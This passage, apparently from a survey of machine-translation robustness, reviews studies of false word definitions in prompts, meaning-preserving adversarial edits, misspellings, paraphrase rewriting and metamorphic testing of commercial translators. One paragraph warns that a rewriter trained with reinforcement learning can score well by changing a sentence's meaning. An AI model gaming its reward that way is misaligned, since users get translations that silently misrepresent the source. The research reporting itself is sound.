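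Reasoning made Qwen3-8B more vulnerable to wrong explanations in the prompt, although it raised the model's accuracy from 31 to 38 per cent in the multiple-choice test by Ye and colleagues. One example suggests that the model followed the prompt even when it had detected the error. The prompt explained French *J'ai la chair de poule* ("I have goosebumps") as meaning "to feel indifferent". The model's reasoning text included both a remark that this conflicted with the actual meaning and the statement that "the user's instruction is to use the hint", and the translation was "I feel indifferent". The experiment therefore measures how closely a model follows the prompt as well as whether it can recognise a wrong explanation.

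In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave 150 familiar Mandarin nouns false meanings, such as "apple" for the word for "programmer", and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them into English under varying instructions. The models used the false meaning in 75 per cent of translations, and in 64 per cent when the sentence fitted only the usual meaning. Even when the prompt told them to ignore new definitions, seven of the nine models used the false meaning more than half the time. That prompt was somewhat contradictory, because it then stated the definition as a plain fact. Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 follow the instruction to ignore the definition, but it made two Qwen models adopt false meanings almost every time.

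The models adopted false meanings less often for common words (71 per cent) than for rare ones (79 per cent), so seeing a word more often in training seems to offer some protection. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that models adopted false meanings more often in languages with less training data.

### Teaching models to reject wrong explanations

"You must have the slab" and "I feel indifferent" are both mistranslations of French idioms, but they need opposite corrections. The first is DeepL's translation of *avoir la dalle*. Its training data probably contained too few useful examples of the idiom, and a correct explanation might have helped. The second came from a model that already had the right meaning of *chair de poule* available but relied too much on the explanation it was given. Making a model rely less on explanations in general should reduce the second kind of error, but it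 also makes correct explanations less useful.

Sun and colleagues observed this trade-off when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Two-thirds of the training examples paired an opposite explanation with a correct translation, and the rest had no explanation. For French, Fidelity with opposite explanations rose from 0.7 to 1.8, and the adoption rate fell from 68 to 11 per cent, but Fidelity with correct explanations fell from 2.5 to 2.2. For Hindi, Fidelity rose from 0.3 to 0.8 with opposite explanations and fell from 2.1 to 1.7 with correct ones.

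Training on a mixture with equal numbers of correct, opposite and missing explanations took away less of the benefit of correct ones. In French, Fidelity was 1.7 with opposite explanations and 2.3 with correct ones. On these figures, the training would improve French results overall if more than about one in six explanations were wrong, assuming that every wrong explanation was the opposite of the truth. For Japanese, where correct explanations lost more of their value, more than two in five would have to be wrong. Literal explanations, which are probably a more common result of a failed search, do less harm, so protecting against them would help less.

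A method that requires no training worked less well. It reduces the explanation's influence whenever the explanation makes the model less certain of the next word. With correct Hindi explanations, it lowered Fidelity from 2.1 to 1.5. When a model is confident in a wrong translation, a correct explanation can make it less certain, and the method then suppresses that explanation.

A model can give more weight to the sentence around a word when the prompt defines the word tentatively. When Wu and colleagues wrote that a word "may mean" something instead of "means" it, the models adopted the false meaning less often. The rate fell from 64 to 39 per cent in sentences that fitted the usual meaning, but only from 86 to 75 per cent in sentences that fitted the false one.

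## Edits that keep the meaning

A drop in quality after an edit counts against a model only if the edit kept the meaning of the source. If someone changes "He's very adversarial" to "He's very friendly", the translation should change too, and it will match the old reference translation less well even though the model has made no mistake. An attack is a search for edits that damage a translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, found that earlier work on attacks had largely ignored whether the edits kept the source's meaning. They count an attack as successful if it keeps the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the translation.

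To turn the criterion into a number, they need a similarity score $s$ that runs from 0 to 1. Let $x$ be the source and $\hat{x}$ the edited source, $y$ the reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations before and after the edit. The relative loss in translation quality is:

$$d=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat{y}_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\right)$$

The attack's success is $s(x,\hat{x})+d$. A value above 1 means the translation lost more meaning than the source did. For $s$, Michel and colleagues chose chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. It correlated better with human judgements of French sentence pairs than BLEU did (0.59 against 0.42).

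In one example, an attack misspelled three words of *Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès* ("They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits" in the reference). The edited sentence's similarity to the original was 0.81. A recurrent network translated the original as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" and the edited version as only "de plus". The translation's score fell by 84 per cent, so the attack's success was 0.81 + 0.84 = 1.65.

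A second example shows a weakness of the measure. The attack misspelled two words of *C'était en Juillet 1969*, and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." A French reader would still understand the source, but the translation lost the month. Yet the formula counts this attack as a failure. The sentence is so short that the misspellings reduced its source similarity to 0.54, and the translation's chrF score did not fall because the reference happened to begin with "This is".

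Michel and colleagues then compared three kinds of attack. Each used the model's internal calculations to find the three replacement words most likely to cause errors. The table shows the averages for a French–English Transformer that takes subwords as input.

| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Relative loss | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| A word with a similar vector | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
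| The same word with letters swapped | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but it also damaged the source most. In one sentence it replaced *pourquoi* ("why") with *construisant* ("building"). Of the French pairs that people judged essentially equal in meaning, 90 per cent had a similarity above 0.78. The average unrestricted edit scored lower, so it probably changed the meaning. Only letter swaps had an average success above 1 in every system tested. Part of their advantage comes from chrF, which gives high scores to edits that leave most characters in place. Under METEOR, which compares whole words and recognises synonyms, the similar-vector replacements scored as closer to the original in German and Czech.

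### Misspelled words in older systems

Spelling errors became a standard test after *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) showed how badly systems handled them. Swapping two inner letters in every word of four letters or more cut a strong German–English system's BLEU score from 34.2 to 3.4. Belinkov and Bisk also collected real errors from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' texts. They had errors for about 40 per cent of the words in the German test set, and replacing those words with misspelled versions lowered the score to 10.7. The same system left most of one scrambled passage untranslated, though a German speaker translated it easily.

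The likely reason is the way systems split words. "Noise" is probably a single token, but "nosie" breaks into pieces that mostly appeared inside other words in the training data. The network therefore receives an unfamiliar sequence, even though the word looks almost the same to a reader. Spelling errors test how much a model depends on familiar written forms, while adding an adjective like "hot" tests how much it depends on familiar neighbouring words.

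Training on misspelled text helped, but mainly against the kind of error in the training data. After training on French text with swapped letters, one network scored 42.6 on swapped letters, as high as an ordinarily trained network on clean text. It scored only 4.9 on keyboard typos and 16.4 on real errors. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, typos and real errors raised the score to between 32 and 37 on every kind of error, but lowered it by more than 5 points on clean text.

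In *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations*, Xu, Aw and colleagues (2021) took a broader view of noise that included correctly spelled words in unfamiliar contexts. They give the example of a Chinese sentence in which someone cuts their hair and "cuts off the punishment", which a system translated as "I got my punishment". Their remedy replaces a tenth of the source words with made-up words during training, and trains an extra layer to restore the vectors that the encoder would have computed from the original sentence. This raised BLEU by about 1 point on average on Chinese–English news. On social media text, made-up words helped nearly twice as much as random real words. The researchers' explanation is that putting a real word in an unsuitable sentence teaches the network something false about that word, and that made-up words avoid this because they have no meaning.

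### Consistency and random splits

A system correctly translated the Finnish sentence *Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta* as "It certainly seems very likely". When one wrong letter turned *tuntuu* into *tumtuu*, the translation became "It will probably darken quite probably", presumably because *tumtuu* resembles *tummuu*, which means "darkens". Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to separate a model's sensitivity to such edits from its general quality. Suppose one system falls from 40 to 38 BLEU on misspelled text while another stays at 37. The first is still the better choice for that text, but it is more sensitive to the errors.

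Their robustness measure is the quality of the translations after the edits divided by the quality before:

$$\mathrm{ROBUST}=\frac{TQ(y'_\delta,\,y)}{TQ(y',\,y)}$$

Here $TQ$ is a quality score such as BLEU, $y$ is the reference, and $y'$ and $y'_\delta$ are the translations of the clean and edited source. The two systems in the example score 0.95 and 1. If quality falls and both measures use the same quality score, this ratio is one minus Michel and colleagues' relative loss. Unlike theirs, it has no term for damage to the source, so it is meaningful only for edits known to be harmless.

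The second measure, consistency, compares the two translations with each other:

$$\mathrm{CONSIS}=\frac{2\,TQ(y'_\delta,y')\,TQ(y',y'_\delta)}{TQ(y'_\delta,y')+TQ(y',y'_\delta)}$$

Measuring consistency requires no reference translation, so researchers can do it on any text. High consistency implies high robustness, because nearly identical translations have nearly the same quality. But a robust model can be inconsistent, since it may produce two different translations that are equally good. The two measures correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. Some of that correlation was inevitable, because Niu and colleagues pooled results from different amounts of noise, and both measures fall as noise increases.

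They used the measures to test subword regularisation, which varies how words are split during training. Ordinary byte pair encoding splits a word the same way every time. A variant, BPE-dropout, skips some merges at random, so "lower" might appear as "low" and "er" in one place and as "lo", "w" and "er" in another. Another method uses the program SentencePiece to sample from several probable splits. With either method, the smaller pieces appear in many more training contexts. The table gives results for English–German Transformers trained on 29 million sentence pairs, where each test word had a 10 per cent chance of being misspelled.

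| Splitting in training | BLEU, clean | BLEU, misspelled | Robustness | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the same | 39.7 | 29.4 | 74.0% | 60.6 |
| Sampled | 39.9 | 31.9 | 80.0% | 66.4 |
| BPE-dropout | 39.7 | 33.1 | 83.6% | 70.7 |

On misspelled text, the three methods ranked in the same order of robustness in all eight translation directions. The models were otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that part of the fragility came from seeing each word in only one written form. But neither method gave a consistent improvement on real Reddit posts and restaurant reviews. Niu and colleagues suggest that the training data may already have contained the common misspellings.

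### How much spelling still matters

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated the spelling tests on newer models. They misspelled between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in a test set and measured how many COMET points each model lost compared with its own score on clean text. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\mathrm{COMET}(p)-\mathrm{COMET}(0)\approx\beta p$$

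Here $p$ is the share of misspelled words. The slope $\beta$, called COMET-slope, estimates the change in score if every word contains an error, so a value near zero is best. The table gives the slopes for English–German.

| Model | Clean COMET | Letters swapped | Letter dropped | Letter doubled | Adjacent key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OPUS (74 million parameters, one language pair) | 84.61 | −73.61 | −69.40 | −56.35 | −74.13 |
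| NLLB (3.3 billion, 202 languages) | 87.82 | −22.45 | −22.13 | −3.73 | −26.20 |
| Tower (7 billion, language model tuned for translation) | 88.21 | −19.42 | −18.42 | −3.21 | −28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | −3.89 | −6.59 | −1.14 | −8.19 |

On clean text, the four models are within 4 points of each other. When one word in ten has swapped letters, the fitted lines imply a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. The extreme fragility that Belinkov and Bisk found was therefore specific to the systems of their time and had largely disappeared from the strongest model in this test.

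Size and the number of languages don't explain the improvement. In English–French, Peters and Martins added M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, and it degraded nearly as much as OPUS. An NLLB model almost the same size as M2M was about as robust as the larger NLLB model. Better word splitting isn't a sufficient explanation either. When they replaced letters with ones from adjacent keys, the average number of pieces per English word rose from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5 and from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB. GPT-3.5 therefore also received unfamiliar sequences of pieces, but it was much more robust to them.

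Peters and Martins do not establish the cause. One plausible cause is that web text contains many misspelled words, so a model trained on enough of it learns the misspellings from their contexts, as it learns any other word. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. The study used generated typos that follow each language's keyboard layout and the way people type. When 70 per cent of the words contained such typos, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 29.7 on translation, compared with 24.2 when the errors ignored the keyboard. At a typo rate of 10 per cent there was no real difference. If this is the explanation, the newer models still rely on their training contexts, which now include more of the errors that people make.

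Zhao and colleagues found that typos lowered the performance of all three model families they tested, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, using 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. On average across translation and four other tasks, typos in 10 per cent of the words lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9 per cent and the largest Gemma model's by 3.7 per cent. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did better overall but were no more robust, and adding example translations to the prompt did not reduce the loss. Translation from English was more robust than translation into English. Peters and Martins found a similar weakness in GPT-3.5, whose slope for swapped letters was −20.89 from Korean into English.

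These tests do not include the strongest models of 2026. Given how little GPT-3.5 lost, ordinary typos in English are unlikely to be a serious problem for these models, but this may not hold for languages with less training data.

Tests on real messages gave results consistent with the artificial ones. Peters and Martins used tweets that annotators had corrected by hand, with edits meant to keep the meaning. In English-to-German translation, OPUS's estimated quality was 6.5 points lower on the original tweets than on the corrected ones, while GPT-3.5's was only 1.2 points lower.

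A model that handles typos well may still struggle with slang, which can use correctly spelled words in new ways. The 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model did fairly well with misspellings, but *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) reports that it did poorly on informal Chinese posts, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 did well. The benchmark has no standard-language versions of these posts, so it can't separate the effect of slang from the models' general quality.

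An LLM translator can also receive misspelled instructions. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, put errors into the prompt and left the text to be translated unchanged. Scores fell, but mostly because the six models added explanations or answered in the wrong language, while the translations stayed fairly stable. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, as its lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Models frequently translated correctly even when the instruction began "Reaajaky fgo trormm". The choice of prompt made more difference than most realistic errors in it.

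### Which remedies are still useful

Correcting spelling before translation is the simplest remedy, but stronger models benefit less from it. In Peters and Martins's English–French test, a neural spelling corrector improved OPUS by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words were misspelled, but made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. On Reddit posts, correction lowered all four models' scores by at least a point, probably because there were few errors to fix and the correctors introduced new ones. Further training on translated Reddit posts worked better, raising OPUS and NLLB by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

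Training on deliberately damaged text works only if the damage keeps the meaning. When Michel and colleagues trained a French–English network on sentences with swapped letters, the relative loss in quality from new letter swaps fell from 24 to 16 per cent, and quality on clean text hardly changed. Training on unrestricted replacements lowered quality on clean text and left the network slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps. Unrestricted replacements can change what the source means, but the altered source is still paired with the old translation, so many of the training examples are wrong. An LLM translator that already copes with typos has little to gain from training on damaged text.

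Random splitting is more promising for language models. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using BPE-dropout and two other random methods. All three made the model more robust to unusual splits of its input, including splits chosen to cause errors. But the tests did not involve translation, and an unusual split of a correctly spelled word is a milder problem than a typo. Random splitting may matter most for languages with little data, because a vocabulary shared among many languages tends to break their words into too many pieces. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites gains of up to 2.5 points from a related method on a multilingual benchmark.

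### Synonyms and paraphrases

Replacing a word with a synonym leaves every word correctly spelled, but it's harder to be sure the meaning has stayed the same. *Paraphrase-Aligned Machine Translation* (2024) gives two Chinese sentences as equivalents. Language models translate 他是不夠有名的人 as "He is not famous enough", but do not produce that translation for 他是一般人. The second sentence literally means "He is an ordinary person", so a translator would have good reason to render it differently. The example is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model by Michel and colleagues' criterion.

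An edit that improves the translation can also reveal what a model has learned. Fadaee replaced difficult source words with more common synonyms before translation, without retraining the system. Like the early systems without subword pieces, the system represented every word outside its 30,000-word vocabulary by the same "unknown" symbol. One such word was "fateful" in "He said Lamb made the fateful 911 call sometime after that". Depending on the method, the replacement was "disastrous", "fatal", "tragic" or "critical".

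Replacing unknown words and words with fewer than 100 training examples with synonyms raised BLEU on the 2014 test set from 15.9 to 17.9 for English–German and from 19.3 to 21.4 for German–English. The synonyms gave a reader no new information, and loose ones like "fatal" slightly distorted the sentence. The improvement therefore shows that the system's ability to translate a meaning depended on whether the word expressing it had appeared often enough in training.

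Most of the gain came from replacing unknown words, though, where the conclusion is almost trivial because a system can't translate a word it can't read. Rare words are a better test because the network had seen them in some training contexts. Replacing them as well changed BLEU by −0.1 to +0.5 points. The gain was largest, at 0.3 to 0.5 points, when Fadaee chose synonyms using word vectors that account for the text's topic. As in Fadaee's back-translation experiments, BLEU is an insensitive measure here. The result also doesn't separate the effect of a word's frequency from that of the variety of its contexts.

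Topic-based synonyms reduced the number of "unknown" symbols in the output by 39 per cent, from 4,931 to 3,003. Synonyms from a paraphrase database reduced it by less than 2 per cent but still raised English–German BLEU by 0.9 to 1.9 points, which is also puzzling. Perhaps replacing an unknown word with a familiar one also helps the network translate the words around it.

Systems that split words into pieces no longer have unknown words of this kind, but rewriting the source can still help. Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, compared 21 ways of rewriting English sentences before the 7-billion-parameter Tower model translated them. The table gives scores from xCOMET, a newer metric related to COMET, on a scale from 0 to 1.

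| Source given to the translator | German | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.898 | 0.868 | 0.794 |
| Paraphrased by the least successful method | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.722 |
| Simplified by Tower itself | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.802 |
| Rewritten only if estimated quality rose | 0.922 | 0.899 | 0.819 |

Simplification was the most reliable method. It tends to replace uncommon words with common ones, as Fadaee did, but it also shortens sentences and untangles their grammar, so the gain may not come from more familiar words. The results in the last row are probably somewhat inflated, because xCOMET both selected the rewrites and helped score them. A second metric, which compares the translation only with the reference, also showed an improvement from selection, but in German it showed almost none from simplification alone.

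Rewrites that were easier to translate tended to keep less of the original meaning (correlations of −0.48 to −0.66). Human judges found that the simplified sentences mostly preserved the meaning, but a rewriter can make a sentence easier to translate by leaving out the difficult part. This risk matters more when developers train the rewriter directly for translation quality, as *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) does with reinforcement learning. Unless the reward also compares the final translation with the original sentence, the rewriter can get a high score for a good translation of a sentence whose meaning it has changed.

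## Edits that change one detail

A speaker in the 2017 WMT test set says *Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden* ("I am relieved and very humble"). A Transformer translated this almost perfectly, as "I am relieved and very modest". In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) then varied where *sehr* ("very") appeared and how often.

| German source | Translation |
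|---|---|
| *Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden* (original) | I am relieved and very modest. |
| *Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden* | I am easier and modest. |
| *Ich bin sehr erleichtert und bescheiden* | I am very much easier and modest. |
| *Ich bin sehr erleichtert und sehr bescheiden* | I am very easy and very modest. |

All four German sentences are grammatical and contain no rare words. Their translations should differ only in where "very" appears, but only the translation of the original sentence contains "relieved". The verb *erleichtern* can mean to relieve a person or to make a task easier, which probably explains where "easier" came from, but not why the model got the word right only when *sehr* stood before *bescheiden* and nowhere else.

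### Four small edits

Fadaee and Monz made similar local edits automatically, using sentence pairs from the WMT test sets of 2013 to 2018. They edited the source and the reference translation together, so each new sentence still had a correct reference.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Drop one of 50 common adverbs | "Rome now has a Martin Luther Square" loses "now" |
| Raise a number by 1 to 5 | "97 Orchard", a book title, becomes "101 Orchard" |
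| Insert a likely word | "she is the only person" becomes "she is also the only person" |
| Swap the gender of a pronoun | "He received considerable appreciation" becomes "She received considerable appreciation" |

Inserting a word carries the greatest risk of producing a bad sentence. Fadaee and Monz therefore looked at the two words on either side of the gap and counted how often each candidate had filled it in the WMT data. With $C$ for the number of occurrences, the probability of inserting $w_3$ between $w_1w_2$ and $w_4w_5$ is:

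$$P(w_3\mid w_1w_2w_4w_5)=\frac{C(w_1w_2w_3w_4w_5)}{\sum_j C(w_1w_2w_jw_4w_5)}$$

The researchers inserted a word if its probability, given the two words on either side, exceeded a fixed threshold. Suppose the data contained "she is [word] the only" 200 times, and the word was "also" in 60 of them. The probability of "also" would be 0.3. The insertion thus creates a five-word sequence that the data already contained. These inserted words are ordinary ones in familiar contexts, unlike the adjectives that Emelin and colleagues chose for their association with a wrong sense.

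Some edits still produced nonsense, such as a birth date of October 34th. Fadaee and Monz argue that this matters little for translation, since a system can translate an impossible date as easily as a real one.

They produced about 10,000 edited sentences and translated them and the originals with two models, a two-layer recurrent network and a six-layer Transformer. Both were trained on the standard WMT 2017 English–German data. The Transformer translated better, scoring 3.7 to 5.5 BLEU points higher on ordinary test sets.

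### How much the translations changed

Fadaee and Monz compared pairs of translations using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. They also measured the span between the first and last change. Both measures count subwords. If only one token changes, the span is zero and the distance is at most two.

A change counted as major if both numbers were above 10 and minor if both were below 10. Requiring both to be above 10 means that a translation in which, for example, only the first and last words differ does not count as a major change. Most changes were minor, but 18 per cent of the recurrent network's translations and 13 per cent of the Transformer's had major changes.

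A major change in a translation is not always an error. When "97 Orchard" became "101 Orchard" in one long sentence, the translation switched from "the US" to "the United States" and from an author who "talks about" a subject to one who "writes" about it, and the word order changed. Annotators judged the two translations equally good. The 18 and 13 per cent figures therefore measure how often the wording was unstable, and would include many harmless paraphrases.

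Changing a number in a sentence can produce several versions of it, so Fadaee and Monz also measured the range of each sentence's scores across its versions. The table shows the average range. TER measures how much editing the translation needs to match the reference. The last row is based on the translation's length as a percentage of the reference's.

| Score | Recurrent network | Transformer |
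|---|---:|---:|
| BLEU | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| METEOR | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| TER | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Length | 5.3 | 3.4 |

Ideally, all of these ranges would be zero, but BLEU is erratic on single sentences, as an example from Fadaee's thesis shows. The English sentence is "Mr Ivanov took up the post in December 2012", and the reference uses the verb form *nahm … an*. The model wrote *hat den Beitrag … übernommen* for 2012 and *nahm den Beitrag … auf* for 2013 and 2014. BLEU rose from 22.8 to 43.7, mainly because the later versions share *nahm* with the reference. Yet *übernehmen* is the usual German verb for taking up a job, so the version with the lower score is arguably better. All three versions also seriously mistranslate the homograph "post" as *Beitrag*, which means a contribution, such as a post on a website, instead of *Posten*.

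### Judging the effect on quality

Because automatic scores are unreliable here, Fadaee and Monz also asked people to compare translations. Eight PhD students working on information and language processing examined 400 randomly chosen cases, each consisting of two sources and their two translations. They first labelled the differences between the translations, then saw the references and ranked the translations by quality.

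The annotators considered 71 per cent of the recurrent network's changes and 68 per cent of the Transformer's to be expected consequences of the edit. Most of the unexpected changes were paraphrases or added and missing words. Quality changed in 26 per cent of the edited sentences for the recurrent network and 19 per cent for the Transformer.

Some of these changes were serious. One German sentence reports a bus accident with 43 elderly passengers. The model correctly described "a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers", but with 45 in place of 43, it wrote "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". It translated the number as an age, perhaps because numbers in news reports are so often ages.

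The 26 and 19 per cent figures show that for roughly a fifth to a quarter of these sentence pairs, the model translated one sentence less well than the other, nearly identical one. They are not error rates, and they don't show that the edits made translations worse. An edited sentence can get the better translation, and Fadaee and Monz do not report how often that happened. There is little reason to expect the original sentence to be easier to translate, so the edits may have improved translations nearly as often as they worsened them. Fadaee's thesis calls the changes "harmful", but the figures don't establish that.

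The translations before and after an edit can also both be bad. The model translated a sentence about a tiring workload (*Pensum*) using the phrase "a demanding child". After the researchers removed *normalerweise* ("usually") from a later clause, it wrote "a hard-to-use", with no noun. The annotators recorded a change in quality, though neither translation conveys the meaning.

The annotators were not required to know German, and those who didn't could compare a translation with the reference but couldn't check the source when the translation departed from the reference for a good reason. The difference of seven percentage points between the models is also uncertain. If each model accounted for half of the 400 cases, it could easily be due to chance.

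Fadaee and Monz suspect that volatility reflects a failure of compositionality, but their experiment does not identify a cause. They did not trace any error to the training data, so near-ties in the beam search could also cause the volatility. Both models were small by current standards and covered only English and German.

### Changing one word in commercial systems

Software engineers developed similar tests because testing a program normally requires knowing the right output, and nobody has a correct translation for every sentence users might enter. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running a program on two related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. A mismatch suggests that at least one output is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

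He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, assumed that replacing one word with another of the same grammatical type should leave the structure of the translation unchanged. They replaced a noun or adjective in an English sentence with words that the language model BERT predicted from the context. They translated all versions into Chinese and used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to list the grammatical relations between the words of each translation. They then added up the differences between translations in how often each type of relation occurred, and reported the sentence if the total exceeded a threshold.

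Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the same sentence with "cute" in place of "smart". With "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". In another sentence, it translated "bastions of privilege" correctly, but when "bastions" was changed to "prisoners", the translation meant "the privilege of prisoners". He and colleagues suspect that the system had learned a pattern from phrases of the form "A of B" in its training data, and that this pattern did not fit the edited phrase. They could not check this without Google's training data.

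The researchers tested Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing translator on 200 sentences from CNN articles. The best version of the method reported 92 suspicious cases for Google, 64 of which contained a translation error, and 100 for Bing, 70 of which did. Precision, the share of reports that were correct, was about 70 per cent for both.

A report counted as correct if either translation contained any error, even one unrelated to the edit. Google's reported cases included 55 errors in the translations of the original sentences and 45 that appeared only in the translation of the edited sentence that deviated most. For Bing, the numbers were 60 and 32. Many of the errors existed before the researchers changed anything. The method is therefore useful for finding bad translations, but its precision is a poor measure of how often an edit turns a good translation into a bad one.

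Removing words can also expose errors. In *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) shortened sentences while keeping their core, then checked whether the core's translation had changed. Google Translate mistranslated "affecting" in "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie", using a Chinese word for influence instead of one for emotionally moving. It translated "affecting" correctly when "similarly" was removed. As with *erleichtert*, the translation of an adjective depended on an adverb that should not have changed its sense.

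From 1,200 sentences, Zhang and colleagues found 5,073 wrong translations by Google and 5,100 by Bing, with a precision of about 65 per cent. Each sentence yields many shortened versions, and the same mistake can recur in several of them, so these are not thousands of independent mistakes.

### Moving a phrase to different surroundings

A tester can also keep a phrase and change everything around it, rather than changing a word and keeping the rest of the sentence. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) takes this idea from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value doesn't change the program's result. The paper applies the idea to noun phrases, which should usually have similar translations wherever they occur.

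Their tool, Purity, extracts noun phrases of up to ten words from a sentence, provided they contain at least three words that carry meaning. It has the system translate each phrase alone, then within the full sentence or a longer phrase. Let $B_r$ be the collection of words in the translation of the phrase alone, and $B_c$ the collection in the longer translation, with repeated words counted separately. The distance is the number of words in the first collection that are missing from the second:

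$$\mathrm{dist}=|B_r\setminus B_c|$$

For Chinese, Purity counts characters instead of words. The measure ignores word order, so moving a phrase within the sentence doesn't change the result.

In one example, Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" acceptably, but when "Holmes in" came before the phrase, the translation meant roughly that Holmes's blood goes bad on the basis of a movie. Bing also translated "the General Motors plant" as the General Motors company. This may be because, as He and colleagues suggest, the company's name often appeared with the Chinese word for "company" in the training data. If so, "General Motors" acted much like one of Emelin and colleagues' attractors.

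Purity found 123 wrong translations by Google and 142 by Bing in the same 200 CNN sentences, with precision of 79.3 and 78.3 per cent respectively. Testers can raise the precision by ignoring small differences, but then they find fewer errors. The table shows the combined results for both systems.

| Missing characters tolerated | Pairs reported | Pairs with an error | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
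| 0 | 420 | 331 | 79% |
| 1 | 272 | 221 | 81% |
| 2 | 122 | 115 | 94% |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | 95% |
| 5 | 13 | 13 | 100% |

He and colleagues also reran structure-invariant testing on these sentences, and its precision was 63 to 71 per cent. TransRepair, another tool that replaces words, scored 55 to 71 per cent. The three tools mostly found different errors. Only 14 wrong translations were found by all three, while 207 were found only by Purity, 155 only by structure-invariant testing and 88 only by TransRepair. The errors that only TransRepair found came mainly from changing a number, such as "five" to "six", so the commercial systems shared at least some of the sensitivity to numbers that Fadaee and Monz had observed.

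Individual errors are easy to correct. Using Purity, He and colleagues found 42 wrong translations by an English–Chinese Transformer they had trained themselves, corrected them by hand and continued training the model on the corrections. The model then translated 40 of the 42 correctly, and its BLEU score on other text hardly changed. But they checked the repair on the same sentences they had used for training, so the result does not show that the model became more stable on new ones.

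### The false-alarm problem

Any test of this kind must distinguish a wrong translation from a different but acceptable one. Purity raised false alarms when Bing used two equally good Chinese words for "parts" in "other parts of the world" and when it spelled the name "Ruth" in two acceptable ways. A few false alarms came from the parser, which once extracted "foreign makers thanks" as a noun phrase from a sentence containing "thanks to".

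Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, measured the problem more carefully. They edited 600 English and 600 Chinese sentences in five ways, including those used in structure-invariant testing and Purity. They removed faulty edits by hand, which left only 175 usable English pairs for structure-invariant testing. In February 2023, they translated the pairs with Google, Bing and the Chinese service Youdao. Two people then judged whether the translations in each pair were really inconsistent, including pairs that the automatic tests had not reported. The table shows the English–Chinese results.

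| Test and system | Really inconsistent pairs | Precision | Share of inconsistencies found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structure-invariant, Google | 33 of 175 | 39% | 48% |
| Structure-invariant, Bing | 26 of 175 | 64% | 27% |
| Structure-invariant, Youdao | 39 of 175 | 38% | 74% |
| Purity, Google | 74 of 456 | 44% | 81% |
| Purity, Bing | 66 of 456 | 51% | 83% |
| Purity, Youdao | 88 of 456 | 48% | 85% |

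These precisions are far below those that He and colleagues reported, partly because Xie and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting only inconsistencies between the two translations and not errors that appeared in both. They also set the thresholds to balance precision against the share of inconsistencies found. Even so, about half or more of the alarms were false in most of these tests. Precision was usually lower from Chinese into English, at 28 to 36 per cent for structure-invariant testing and 23 to 51 per cent for Purity.

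Synonyms caused 88 per cent of Purity's false alarms on Google's English–Chinese translations. Nearly half of the false alarms in structure-invariant testing arose because it compares whole sentences, and harmless differences add up. Comparing structures also misses real errors. When the researchers changed "treasury secretary" to "interior secretary" in one sentence, Google's translation of "taking down listing", at the far end of the sentence, changed in meaning from removing a product from sale to deleting a list. Google had also added "US" before "treasury secretary" but not before "interior secretary", presumably because "US treasury secretary" is a common phrase. The test did not flag the error because the two translations had similar grammar.

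Xie and colleagues' own method matches the corresponding parts of the two translations and compares their meanings. In English–Chinese translation, its precision was 58–62 per cent for the structure-invariant pairs and 60–66 per cent for the Purity pairs, so about four in ten alarms were false. Precision improved in every case except the structure-invariant pairs on Bing, where it fell from 64 to 58 per cent but the share of inconsistencies found rose from 27 to 81 per cent.

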